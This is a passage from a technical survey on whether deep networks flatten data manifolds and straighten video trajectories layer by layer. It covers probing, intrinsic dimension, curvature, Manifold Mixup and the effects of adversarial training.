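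A plausible explanation is that a feature is most readable at the last layer only if the output depends on it directly. An image classifier outputs the class, and class separability peaks at the last layer. A language model predicts the next word, and by the last layer a paragraph's sentiment matters only as far as it affects that word. If so, the two patterns don't conflict, and "deeper layers disentangle" is too general a claim for either kind of network.

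The result at a single layer can also depend on which feature is probed. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small model of the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for black and white discs were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no linear function of those two yes-or-no facts can compute it. A poor probe score may therefore mean that the researcher has picked the wrong variable.

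The term "non-linear" also needs care. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which the survey lists as a counterexample to linear representation. The circle contradicts the idea that each feature has its own direction, but a linear probe could still identify every day, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six.

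## Testing whether the data manifold becomes flatter

A network can separate its classes by folding the data while leaving each class as curved as before, so flatness requires separate tests. The oldest test relies on the fact that the midpoint between two points on a flat shape also lies on the shape, or close to it.

The midpoint between the two ends of a half circle of radius 1 is the centre of the circle, which is a distance of 1 from the curve. If a layer unrolls the half circle into a straight segment, the midpoint between the ends lies on the segment, at the point that was the top of the arc. The test is only informative for points that are far apart. If two points on the half circle are ten degrees apart, their midpoint is only 0.004 from the curve, so close neighbours pass the test on any smooth curve.

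### Interpolating between examples

Bengio and colleagues ran this test in 2012 on contractive autoencoders and deep belief networks they had trained without labels on images of digits and faces. Both kinds of network can decode a representation back into an image. The researchers averaged the representations of a test image and one of its neighbours, decoded the average and looked at the result. They compared averages taken in raw pixels, at the first layer and at the second layer.

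When they averaged the pixels of a face and its 200th nearest neighbour, the result could have two overlapping mouths, but averaging at the second layer and decoding the result gave a face with one mouth. With the nearest neighbour, depth made no visible difference, as expected from the half circle. Between images of different classes, averaging in pixel space produced implausible mixtures, while at the second layer the decoded image jumped almost directly from one class to the other.

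To put numbers on this, they decoded 500 midpoints at a time, using neighbours from the 1st to the 500th. They then placed a small bump of probability on each decoded image and computed how probable real test images were under the sum of the bumps. Midpoints from deeper layers scored higher. So did images decoded after adding random noise to a deeper representation. The same score also rose for images that the networks generated by random walks at each layer:

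| Network | Digits, layer 1 | Digits, layer 2 | Faces, layer 1 | Faces, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | 68 | 121 | 592 | 2,110 |
| Deep belief network | −244 | 138 | 604 | 1,909 |

These scores depend on the decoder as well as on the shape of the manifold. If a decoder returned the nearest training image for any representation, every midpoint would decode to a perfect image, however curved the manifold was. The abrupt jumps between classes suggest that the real decoders behaved somewhat like this. The noise result does not isolate flatness either, since a random step can move off a flat manifold as easily as a curved one. Bengio and colleagues treat it mainly as evidence that plausible images fill more of the space in deeper layers.

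An ordinary classifier has no decoder, so researchers cannot apply this test to it directly. Later researchers have mostly measured the shape of the representations themselves.

### Components, coordinates and curvature

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies, in order of variance. The number of components needed to cover 90% of the variance is a measure of linear dimension. A flat manifold never needs more components than it has dimensions. The half circle has one dimension but needs two components, because the main direction covers only 84% of the variance.

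Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, whatever their overall shape. The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data have d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ. In high dimensions most neighbours are therefore almost equally far away, and the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is close to 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

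$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln \mu_j}.$$

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Their logarithms add up to 1.376, so the estimate is 4/1.376, or about 2.9 dimensions. A real estimate needs many more points. Multiplying a whole layer by 10 leaves the ratios unchanged, so this measure, unlike raw sensitivities, doesn't depend on the layer's scale.

Curvature describes how quickly a shape bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r at every point. A higher-dimensional surface has several principal curvatures, which measure how much it bends away from the tangent plane in different directions. Multiplying a layer by 10 divides all of them by 10, so the rescaling objection does apply here.

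A manifold can have a very low intrinsic dimension and still be far from flat. Consider the curve

$$t \mapsto (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 100t,\ \sin 100t).$$

A single number, t, determines the position on this curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. But its 200 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so 180 principal components are needed to explain 90% of the variance.

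| Shape | Components for 90% of variance | Intrinsic dimension | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half circle of radius 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half circle of radius 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Straight segment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Winding curve in 200 dimensions | 180 | 1 | 0.13 |

The winding curve lies on a sphere of radius 10 and bends only slightly more sharply than a circle of that radius. It needs so many components because it is long and keeps turning in new directions. A component count far above the intrinsic dimension therefore shows that a shape is not flat as a whole, but does not measure how sharply it bends at any point.

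### Intrinsic dimension rises, then falls

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to image classifiers, starting with a VGG-16 fine-tuned on 1,440 rendered views of 40 objects. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose at the first pooling layer and then fell steadily. At the fourth pooling layer it was about 19, although that layer has about 100,000 units.

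They then measured 14 networks trained on ImageNet, from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and analysing each category separately. In all the VGGs and ResNets, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 in the first 20% to 40% of the network's depth, then fell to around ten at the output. AlexNet fitted this pattern less well. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in DINOv2 and CLIP, two image models trained without class labels.

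The fall in the estimate depends on what the network has learned. In networks with random weights, the estimate barely changed across layers. In a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate stayed high in the last hidden layer. Among the ImageNet networks, the estimate at that layer ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors on new images (r = 0.94).

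But the low-dimensional manifolds were not flat. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the intrinsic dimension was about 18, while capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. To rule out an estimation error, Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the representations. TwoNN estimated an intrinsic dimension about a hundred times higher for these points, so the low estimate for the real data reflects structure that the covariance does not capture. The researchers conclude that networks which generalise put data on low-dimensional manifolds that are not necessarily flat. The data could also form many small flat pieces tilted in different directions, which would produce the same gap between intrinsic dimension and number of components.

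A more recent study appears to find the opposite link with accuracy. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effective dimension of 52 ImageNet classifiers. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, this is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

After adjustment for the number of parameters, networks with a higher effective dimension at the output were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.67 on ImageNet. By contrast, Ansuini and colleagues had linked higher accuracy to a lower dimension.

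Both results can be true, because effective dimension, like the component count, measures how many directions the data varies in. The winding curve, for example, has an effective dimension of 200. More accurate networks may therefore represent the data with fewer coordinates but spread it over more directions, which would be the opposite of flattening. However, effective dimension also includes the differences between class means. With a thousand classes, these differences can span many directions even if each class has shrunk to a point, so Yadav's result is weak evidence about the shape of any one class.

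### The rise cannot be a rise in true dimension

TwoNN is unreliable in the range where the hump lies. The typical ratio between the two distances is e^(1/d), which is 2.7 in one dimension, 1.05 in 20 and 1.01 in 100. In high dimensions, small irregularities in the data can therefore outweigh the effect of dimension on the ratio. Ansuini and colleagues say that estimates above about 20 should be treated as lower bounds. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested the estimator on manifolds of known dimension and found that its bias grows drastically with the true dimension.

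One might hope that the pattern over depth survives even if the values are too low. Schulte and Rügamer prove that its rising half cannot be right. Almost every standard layer is a Lipschitz map, which means that it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. All data within a distance r of a point x therefore end up within Lr of its image h(x). For small r, the share of the data within that distance scales as rᵈ, and these two facts together imply

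$$d_{\text{after}}(h(x)) \le d_{\text{before}}(x).$$

A layer can lower or preserve the true dimension of the data manifold but can't raise it, even if each class has its own separate manifold. Yet estimates of this dimension rise within single ImageNet classes in a ResNet-34, and in the early layers of three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B). Schulte and Rügamer conclude that these estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension.

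The estimates may still be informative about something else, because the theorem concerns distances that shrink to zero, whereas TwoNN uses the actual gaps between neighbouring data points. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of a manifold stretched so far along one coordinate that an estimator measures it as one-dimensional. Suppose 1,000 random points lie on a strip 100 long and 0.01 wide. Their nearest neighbours are about 0.05 away, several times the strip's width, so the estimate is close to 1. If a layer multiplies the width by 1,000, the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension was 2 all along.

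On this reading, the estimate first rises because early layers amplify faint directions until they are as large as the gaps between data points. The later fall may likewise mean that layers shrink some directions without removing them. Neither the rise nor the fall is evidence that the manifold flattens or bends. The rise also doesn't always occur. In trained convolutional networks, the estimate fell steadily with depth on the artificial hierarchical data used in the 2023 paper.

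### Curvature over depth

Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, measured curvature itself. Curvature is a local property, and the images in CIFAR-10 are too far apart to reveal it, so they made close neighbours artificially. They split each image into components by singular value decomposition and picked out the ten smallest. Removing every possible subset of these ten gave 1,024 nearly identical copies. They passed the copies through the network and, at each layer, fitted a tangent space with the dimension given by TwoNN. For each direction α perpendicular to the tangent space, they then fitted a quadratic function of the displacement u within it:

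$$f^\alpha(x+u) \approx f^\alpha(x) + u^\top \nabla f^\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top H^\alpha u.$$

The eigenvalues of the matrix H^α are the principal curvatures for that direction. A layer's score is the mean of their absolute values over all perpendicular directions and images.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this curvature score was 0.00016 at the input. It jumped in the first block, stayed around 0.1 through most of the network and reached 3.0 at the class scores. Three VGGs and three ResNets showed the same pattern on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In untrained VGGs, curvature matched the trained networks for the first half of the layers but then fell to practically zero. In untrained ResNets, it stayed constant until it dropped sharply at the last layer.

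This is evidence against the simple view that training should make the last layers the flattest. The size of the final jump even correlated with accuracy, both across networks and during training. Still, there are reasons to be careful with these numbers.

The method starts from a patch that is already flat. Each copy is the original image minus some of the same ten components, so the copies are the corners of a ten-dimensional box in pixel space. A network can only keep such a patch flat or bend it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether networks flatten the curved manifolds that objects trace when they turn or move, which is what the untangling hypothesis is about.

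The score also depends on the layer's width. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer and ten class scores after it. If the patch bends in only a few directions, hundreds of values near zero pull down the average before the last layer but not after it. This could account for much of the 30-fold jump and would explain why the jump is smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred class scores. Width cannot explain why the score drops at the same layer in untrained ResNets, or why the jump grows during training. Training does seem to raise curvature at the end of the network, though how much is uncertain.

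The last layer is linear, so it can't bend a flat patch, but it can sharpen an existing bend. For example, the parabola y = 0.1x² has a curvature of 0.2 at its lowest point. If a linear map compresses it horizontally to a tenth of its width, the curvature there becomes 20. A last layer that shrinks the variation within each class could increase curvature in the same way. The final rise in curvature may therefore be a side effect of the compression that makes classes compact, and may not make them harder to read out.

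Kaufman and Azencot also found that in ResNet-18, neither the intrinsic dimension nor the gap between it and the component count followed the curvature profile. We wouldn't expect them to, as the example of the winding curve shows.

### Curvature with known factors

A better test would use neighbours that differ in pose, size or position. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built such data by rendering images on dense, regular grids of parameter values. One dataset has simple shapes that vary in size, orientation and two position coordinates. The other has 20 photographed objects that vary in viewing angle, size and rotation within the image. A regular grid makes it possible to compute derivatives from differences between adjacent images, without inferring the manifold from scattered points.

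They used the grids to follow both datasets through a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose training encourages it to represent different factors separately. In deeper layers, curvature rose and reach fell. The reach of a manifold is the largest distance from it within which every point has a single closest point on the manifold. For a circle, it equals the radius. Reach falls if the manifold bends more sharply or if two parts that are far apart along the manifold come close together. The distances between classes grew towards the narrow middle layer.

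Like the 2012 networks, this one learned without labels, but the manifolds became more curved with depth. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a good decoder can turn points off a curved manifold into plausible images. The newer measurement is better evidence about shape because it needs no decoder, but it covers only one kind of network, and Koulakis and Seibold present it as an illustration of their method. Very fine steps on a fixed pixel grid can also introduce artefacts into the curvature.

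They also checked how well curvature can be estimated without a grid. On spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid, whose exact curvature is known, a general-purpose estimator from 2021 made much larger errors than the grid method, even when given the best possible neighbourhood size for every point. Kaufman and Azencot had validated their own estimator on two-dimensional spheres and ellipsoids, a far easier case than a high-dimensional manifold in a layer with hundreds of features. The grid method works only up to about five dimensions, so it cannot be used on ordinary photographs.

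### Training a network to be flat

If flatness makes representations better, then training for flatness should help. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, proposed a way to do this. At each training step, the method picks a layer i at random, runs two batches of images up to that layer and mixes their representations and their labels in the same proportion λ:

$$\tilde h = \lambda h_i(x) + (1-\lambda)h_i(x'), \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'.$$

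The rest of the network has to predict the mixed label from the mixed representation. This method builds on input mixup, which mixes only the images themselves.

Verma and colleagues explain the expected flattening with two classes, red and blue. The midpoint between one red and one blue example should get the label "half red". If the same point also lies near the blue end of a line between another red and blue pair, it should get the label "95% blue". No function can satisfy both, so training has to rearrange the representations until such conflicts disappear.

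They also offer a proof, but it guarantees little. For K classes and a layer of n units, the loss can reach zero with each class confined to a subspace of n − K + 1 dimensions. With ten classes, each class must then collapse to a point in a layer of nine units, but in a layer of 1,000 units it has 991 dimensions, enough for almost any shape.

By "flatter" they mean that a class varies in fewer directions. To test this, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST and computed the singular values of each class's representations at the first hidden layer. These values measure the spread along each principal direction:

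| Training | Largest value | Sum of the others | Others as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.73 | 78.67 | 60% |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 68% |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 73% |
| Input mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 67% |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 56% |

Manifold Mixup nearly halved the sum of the smaller values, far more than any other method did. But it also cut the largest value by almost 40%, so most of the change is an overall shrinking of the representation. The smaller values' share of the total, which does not depend on scale, fell only from 60% to 56%.

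Cho, in *Manifold mixup*, a blog post, doubts that the method has any lasting reason to flatten anything. Cho takes the case where the network predicts a number and the part after the mixing is linear. The error on a mixed example is then the same mixture of the two original errors:

$$\tilde y - g_i(\tilde h) = \lambda\,[\,y - f(x)\,] + (1-\lambda)\,[\,y' - f(x')\,].$$

Once the network fits the original examples, the error on every mixture is also zero. The gradient then vanishes, and training stops changing the representation, whether or not it is flat.

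Cho's argument is correct for mixing just before a linear output. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is non-linear and can fit both originals while getting the mixture wrong, so some pressure remains and the objection doesn't refute the claim. Cho accepts that the method improves accuracy but calls the reason a mystery. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the error of an 18-layer ResNet from 4.83% to 2.95%, compared with 3.82% for input mixup. Because the mechanism is in doubt, these gains aren't good evidence that flatness helps.

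The two methods rank in the opposite order on curvature. In Kaufman and Azencot's ResNet-50, Manifold Mixup left curvature almost unchanged, while input mixup lowered it about tenfold in most layers. Reducing the number of directions of variance and reducing bending are evidently different goals. The comparison is confounded, however, because the baseline network had weight decay and a learning-rate schedule that the two mixup networks lacked, and these could account for some of the tenfold difference.

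Random noise in training can also lower curvature. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained small networks on inputs defined by two angles. The correct answer was 1 if exactly one of the angles lay in the upper half of its circle. During training they added noise to the angles, so the noisy inputs stayed on the input manifold. They then computed the hidden layer's Gaussian curvature, which for an ordinary surface is the product of its two principal curvatures. With more noise, curvature near the class centres fell, and above a certain noise level it became negative.

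A surface with negative Gaussian curvature is shaped like a saddle, so the noisiest networks were no longer becoming flatter. Even zero Gaussian curvature does not guarantee flatness, since a cylinder has it too. Flatness is also not necessarily desirable. In the same study, networks that started from large weights had a mostly flat hidden layer and failed on a region of inputs held out from training, while networks that started from small weights developed sharp peaks of curvature at the class centres and handled that region correctly.

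### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training also perturbs the inputs, but it uses the most harmful perturbation and doesn't restrict it to the data manifold, so the result for random noise only hints at what to expect. There is little direct evidence, and layer-by-layer comparisons of curvature or intrinsic dimension between standard and adversarially trained networks are hard to find.

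Several studies examine closely related questions. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) reports that both linear and intrinsic dimension in the early layers of two ResNets predict how vulnerable the networks are to worst-case perturbations. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) estimates intrinsic dimension layer by layer in vision and language models to explain the effects of adversarial training. Ismalej and colleagues used M-PHATE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data in few dimensions, to follow their small digit classifiers during training. They saw structural differences between adversarially trained and standard networks, but these visualisations do not measure flatness.

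The clearest measurements suggest that robustness does not require any particular dimension. *Parseval Networks* (2017) introduces a training method that keeps each layer from amplifying changes to its input. It measures dimension by counting the directions that hold 99% of the summed singular values of a layer's representations. In the third and fourth layers, Parseval networks used about 81% and 56% of the available dimensions. Networks trained with a different method that also increased robustness used 0.4%. Seguin and colleagues likewise found that single-image manifolds had similar dimension in robust and non-robust networks.

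Two other findings concern different kinds of curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, show that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. This describes the network's response around an image, so the manifold of representations could still bend as much as before. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) also finds a strong reduction, but in the curvature of the paths that videos trace through the representation.

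The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. If the hump in estimated dimension comes from early layers amplifying faint directions, adversarial training should lower the hump, because it reduces amplification in those layers. To remove the effect of scale from curvature, researchers would need to multiply each curvature value by the size of the manifold. They would also need images that vary in known factors, so that the manifold is curved at the input and can become flatter.

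## Testing whether gradual changes follow straighter paths

Measuring the curvature of a whole manifold takes many closely spaced images, but a short video is enough to measure how sharply one path along it bends. Each layer represents the video's frames as a series of points, and the untangling hypothesis predicts that the path through them bends less in deeper layers. On this measure, adversarial training often reverses the pattern found in standard networks.

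### The turning angle

Let z_t = h_i(x_t) be the representation of frame t at layer i. The step between successive frames and the angle between successive steps are

$$v_t = z_t - z_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}.$$

The curvature of the path is the mean of c_t over the video. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees, because its steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.2) turns by about 11 degrees. A straight line has a curvature of 0 degrees, and a path that reverses direction at every frame has a curvature of 180 degrees.

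Multiplying a whole layer by 10 leaves every angle the same, but rescaling a single neuron can change the angles. If the second coordinate of the 11-degree path is multiplied by 10, the path turns by 63 degrees. In a ReLU network, the next layer can undo this change exactly, so the rescaling objection still applies to individual neurons.

The angle also ignores the length of the steps, which matters because researchers often value straight paths for making the next frame predictable. The simplest prediction repeats the last step, which gives 2z₂ − z₁ for the third frame. A path through the points 0, 1 and 100 on a line has zero curvature, but this method predicts 2 for the third point instead of 100. *Slow and steady feature analysis* (2015) trained features to make this kind of prediction accurate and tested them by ranking candidate images by their distance from the predicted point.

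### A moving dot turns by 120 degrees

Even simple motion follows a very crooked path in pixel space. Suppose a white dot, one pixel wide, moves along a black row by one pixel per frame. Each step switches one pixel off and the next one on, and the following step switches that second pixel off. Successive steps therefore partly cancel, and the path turns by 120 degrees at every frame. In a representation that held only the dot's position, the path would be straight.

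A layer can also reduce the angle by blurring each frame or averaging frames together. Blurring the dot over three pixels with weights 1, 2 and 1 lowers the angle from 120 to about 76 degrees, and averaging each frame with the next one lowers it to 90. Both operations are linear, so neither can untangle the classes.

Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the true path is straight with steps of length s, and each frame adds independent noise of length n. In a space of many dimensions, the angle then satisfies approximately

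$$\cos c \approx \frac{s^2-n^2}{s^2+2n^2}.$$

Noise half as long as a step makes a straight path appear to turn by 60 degrees, and noise as long as a step by 90 degrees. Unrelated frames give 120 degrees. A higher frame rate shortens the steps but not the noise, so it can raise the measured curvature of the same scene. Absolute angles from different sets of videos are therefore hard to compare, and most studies report how much the angle changes from its value in pixel space.

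### Human vision

Hénaff and colleagues introduced the measure in 2019 to study human perception. They could not record a person's representation directly, so they inferred the distance between two frames from how often observers confused them. Observers saw three images in quick succession, the middle one identical to the first or the last, and had to pick the odd one out. The more often they were right, the further apart the two frames were in perception. On a curved path, the distance from the first frame of a sequence to the third is shorter than the two steps between them combined, so the researchers could estimate curvature from these distances.

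Natural videos followed straighter paths in perception than in pixels. Artificial videos that faded from the first frame to the last followed perfectly straight paths in pixel space but curved paths in perception. Human vision therefore seems to straighten natural changes specifically. The image-recognition networks in the same study did not straighten the natural videos.

*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* reports a similar effect in recordings from V1. The amount of straightening in human perception probably depends on the videos and how people view them. In *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, perceptual curvature for six videos fell by a median of 46 degrees at the centre of gaze, 59 degrees just outside it and 40 degrees in the periphery.

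### Standard and adversarially trained classifiers

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues applied the measure to a wide range of networks in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*. The preprint is from 2026 but the conference poster is from 2023, so the networks are older than the preprint's date suggests. They used 12 greyscale videos from the human experiments, each 11 frames long, showing natural motion such as rippling water or a person walking down a crowded street. They computed the curvature at each layer and subtracted the video's curvature in pixel space.

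In a layer-by-layer comparison of image classifiers, paths at the layer just before the class scores were more curved than in the pixels for every standard network and straighter for every adversarially trained one. The class scores gave similar results. Reducing each layer to its first 2, 5, 10 or 100 principal components did not change whether a standard or an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the straighter paths, so differences in layer width are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

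The budget and norm of the training attacks also mattered. In ResNet-50s trained against attacks in the maximum norm, a larger budget (ε) gave straighter paths. Networks trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length had the straightest paths, but the size of their budget made little difference. Harrington and colleagues suggest that Euclidean training may do better because it allows a larger ε, but the two kinds of ε are not in the same units. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. That is about twice the Euclidean budget of 3 used for ImageNet, so a larger budget cannot explain the difference. Perhaps the way each norm spreads the attack over the pixels does.

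Among the ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, the networks that reduced curvature more were also more accurate under one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The networks had different training budgets, and a larger budget could cause both the lower curvature and the higher accuracy, so this doesn't show that straight paths protect a network. Networks that were more accurate on unaltered images tended to straighten paths less.

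Another test used VGGSound, a large collection of videos unlike the training images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had lower curvature than a standard one, and the probability it gave to the correct label varied less from frame to frame. Harrington and colleagues interpreted this steadiness as a benefit of straighter paths. However, Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had smaller gaps between their highest scores. If the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is also less confident, its probabilities have less room to vary, whatever the shape of the path.

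Vision transformers follow the same pattern where both standard and adversarially trained versions are available. A standard transformer increased curvature throughout its layers. A transformer trained without labels, using DINO, also increased curvature, but its paths were somewhat straighter. CrossViT, which processes patches of two sizes in separate branches, straightened the videos in one branch but lost the effect when the branches joined. An adversarially trained CrossViT straightened them progressively, though its training also encouraged invariance to rotation, which may have contributed to the straightening.

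### The video matters as much as the network

Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, used the same videos but made the comparison cleaner by using one architecture, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, for all their main networks. Besides standard and adversarially trained networks, they tested networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, an untrained network, one trained without labels, and two trained with unusually light or heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops).

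Only training on noise or adversarial examples produced lasting straightening. Some of the other networks reduced curvature in their earliest layers, but the effect disappeared in later layers. The untrained network did not straighten the videos, so the architecture alone is not enough to produce straightening.

Toosi and Issa list the average change in curvature for each of 11 videos. The last two columns below summarise those figures. "Under attack" means under a weak attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.1.

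| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean change in curvature | Videos straighter than in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | 52.3% | +4.4° | 4 of 11 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm, ε = 4 | 62.8% | 61.4% | −8.9° | 6 of 11 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm, ε = 8 | 48.3% | 47.0% | −11.6° | 6 of 11 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean, ε = 3 | 58.5% | 57.8% | −16.0° | 8 of 11 |
| Noise, level 0.25 | 39.4% | 36.0% | −7.6° | 6 of 11 |
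| Noise, level 0.5 | 23.8% | 22.2% | −13.5° | 6 of 11 |
| Noise, level 1 | 10.6% | 10.2% | −19.9° | 9 of 11 |

The results varied widely between videos. The standard network straightened a video of leaves by 59 degrees but made one of a prairie 50 degrees more curved. Even the network with Euclidean adversarial training made the prairie video 30 degrees more curved. Whether a network straightens natural videos on average therefore depends heavily on which videos are included, and this test used only a dozen.

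The difference between the two networks is much more stable. In all 11 videos, the path was 8 to 36 degrees straighter after Euclidean adversarial training than after standard training. The safer conclusion is therefore that adversarial training lowers curvature relative to standard training. Standard networks end above the pixel baseline and robust ones below it, but this result may not hold for another set of videos.

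The noise results show that perturbations don't have to be adversarial to straighten paths. They also show that a network can follow straight paths and still classify poorly, since the network with the straightest paths in the table gets only a tenth of unaltered images right. The test is partly unfair because that network learned from noisy images. But a network that responds only to a few coarse properties of an image could follow straight paths for that reason alone.

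Here too, straightness doesn't track accuracy under attack. The standard network is more accurate under attack than all three noise-trained networks, but only because its accuracy before the attack is much higher. The straighter networks all lose little accuracy under attack, at most 3.4 points compared with 23 for the standard network.

Toosi and Issa then tried to recreate a video's intermediate frames from its first and last frames. They computed evenly spaced points on the line between the two frames' representations and searched for images that would produce those points. With robust networks, the images resembled the real intermediate frames, while with a standard network they looked more like a blurry fade. For the water video, similarity to the real frames was 0.76 after Euclidean adversarial training and 0.47 after standard training, on a scale where 1 means identical. However, the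 images depend on the search as well as the representation, just as the results of the 2012 interpolation tests depended on the decoders, so the higher similarity may only mean that robust networks are easier to invert.

Blurring alone cannot explain the straightening. A linear blur would leave a fade perfectly straight, yet fades became much more curved in the robust networks, as they do in human perception. On natural videos, the robust networks reduced curvature by nearly 30 degrees at their peak, close to the value that Toosi and Issa give for human perception. They give a value of about 10 degrees for monkey V1.

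### Robust networks without straight paths

Some robust networks do not straighten natural videos. The clearest case is the type Dapello and colleagues tested, which begins with a noisy model of V1. Toosi and Issa found straightening only in the front end of such a network. Harrington and colleagues tested a version with different later layers. Curvature fell in the layers before the noise, jumped far above the pixel level when the noise was added, and did not recover.

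The noise formula predicts the jump in curvature, since independent noise in each frame bends any path. But when Harrington and colleagues turned the noise off, curvature still rose after the front end, though by less. They conclude that adversarial training straightens paths, and that robustness alone does not. Toosi and Issa's noise-trained networks suggest more broadly that training on perturbed pixels straightens paths, whether the perturbations are adversarial or random.

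Robustness to other kinds of change does not reliably straighten paths either. Harrington and colleagues tested three networks that were among the best on a benchmark of images corrupted by faults such as blur and fog. None reduced curvature below the pixel level, although one had been through a modified form of adversarial training. They also tested networks built to give the same answer when an image shifts slightly. This design lowered curvature only a little in ResNet-50, but it did seem to help in AlexNet. Adversarial training left AlexNet's curvature close to the pixel level, and they suggest that such a small network gains little from it.

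The task also matters. A segmentation network labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. Harrington and colleagues measured 12 of these networks, covering two architectures, two datasets, and three kinds of training (one standard and two adversarial). Adversarial training lowered curvature slightly, but in all 12 networks the paths ended up more curved than they were in the pixels. A possible reason is that, as with the moving dot, a correct map of a small moving object has to switch pixels on and off as the object moves. The map's path must therefore be curved, and the layers that prepare the map may need to keep some of that motion.

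PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, is an even simpler case. If its predictions are right, its output is the video itself and has the same curvature. In the versions tested, curvature rose in the first block, fell through the rest of the network and returned to about the pixel level at the output. Penalising curvature in one inner layer during training made the path there much straighter, but raised the squared error of the predictions from 0.0069 to 0.0098. Repeating the previous frame gives an error of 0.0212. Neither experiment is strong evidence about classifiers, but both are evidence against treating straightness as a general sign of a good representation.

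### Training for straight paths

If perturbed training produces straight paths, one can also ask whether training for straight paths produces robustness. Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, trained networks without labels to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right],$$

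which is the negative average cosine of the turning angle. On its own, this loss has a useless solution, in which every video moves along the same line whatever it shows. They therefore added two terms, one that keeps each output varying across images and one that keeps different outputs from duplicating each other. For comparison, they trained the same architecture with an invariance objective, which pulls together the representations of different frames from one sequence.

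The first test used artificial videos of handwritten digits that moved, grew, shrank or rotated. In the network trained for straightness, paths became straighter layer by layer, most of all near the output, where the loss applied. In the network trained with the invariance objective, paths straightened at first and then curved again, ending slightly more curved than they were in the pixels. The linear operations increased straightness, and the ReLUs usually reduced it. A ReLU bends any path that crosses the point where a neuron switches on. For example, it changes the straight path (−1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) into (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3), which turns by 45 degrees.

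The straightened representation also kept more information. A decoder could recover a digit's position, size and orientation from it, but not from the invariant representation. The decoder could also predict their values in the next frame nearly as well, but these predictions failed when a digit bounced off an edge. Because the decoder was non-linear, the result shows that the factors are present, but not that a linear function can recover them. A linear classifier could recover the digit's identity from both representations.

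To test robustness, they trained a ResNet-18 on three-frame sequences made from CIFAR-10 images, with a second straightness loss added after its first block. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its representations. The straightened network was more accurate than the invariant one under Gaussian noise and under a 500-step PGD attack with perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean images. It also did better on many of 18 kinds of image corruption, but not on changes such as brightness and contrast, which the invariant network had effectively learned to ignore. Adding the straightness loss to four existing methods of training without labels made all four more robust to attack.

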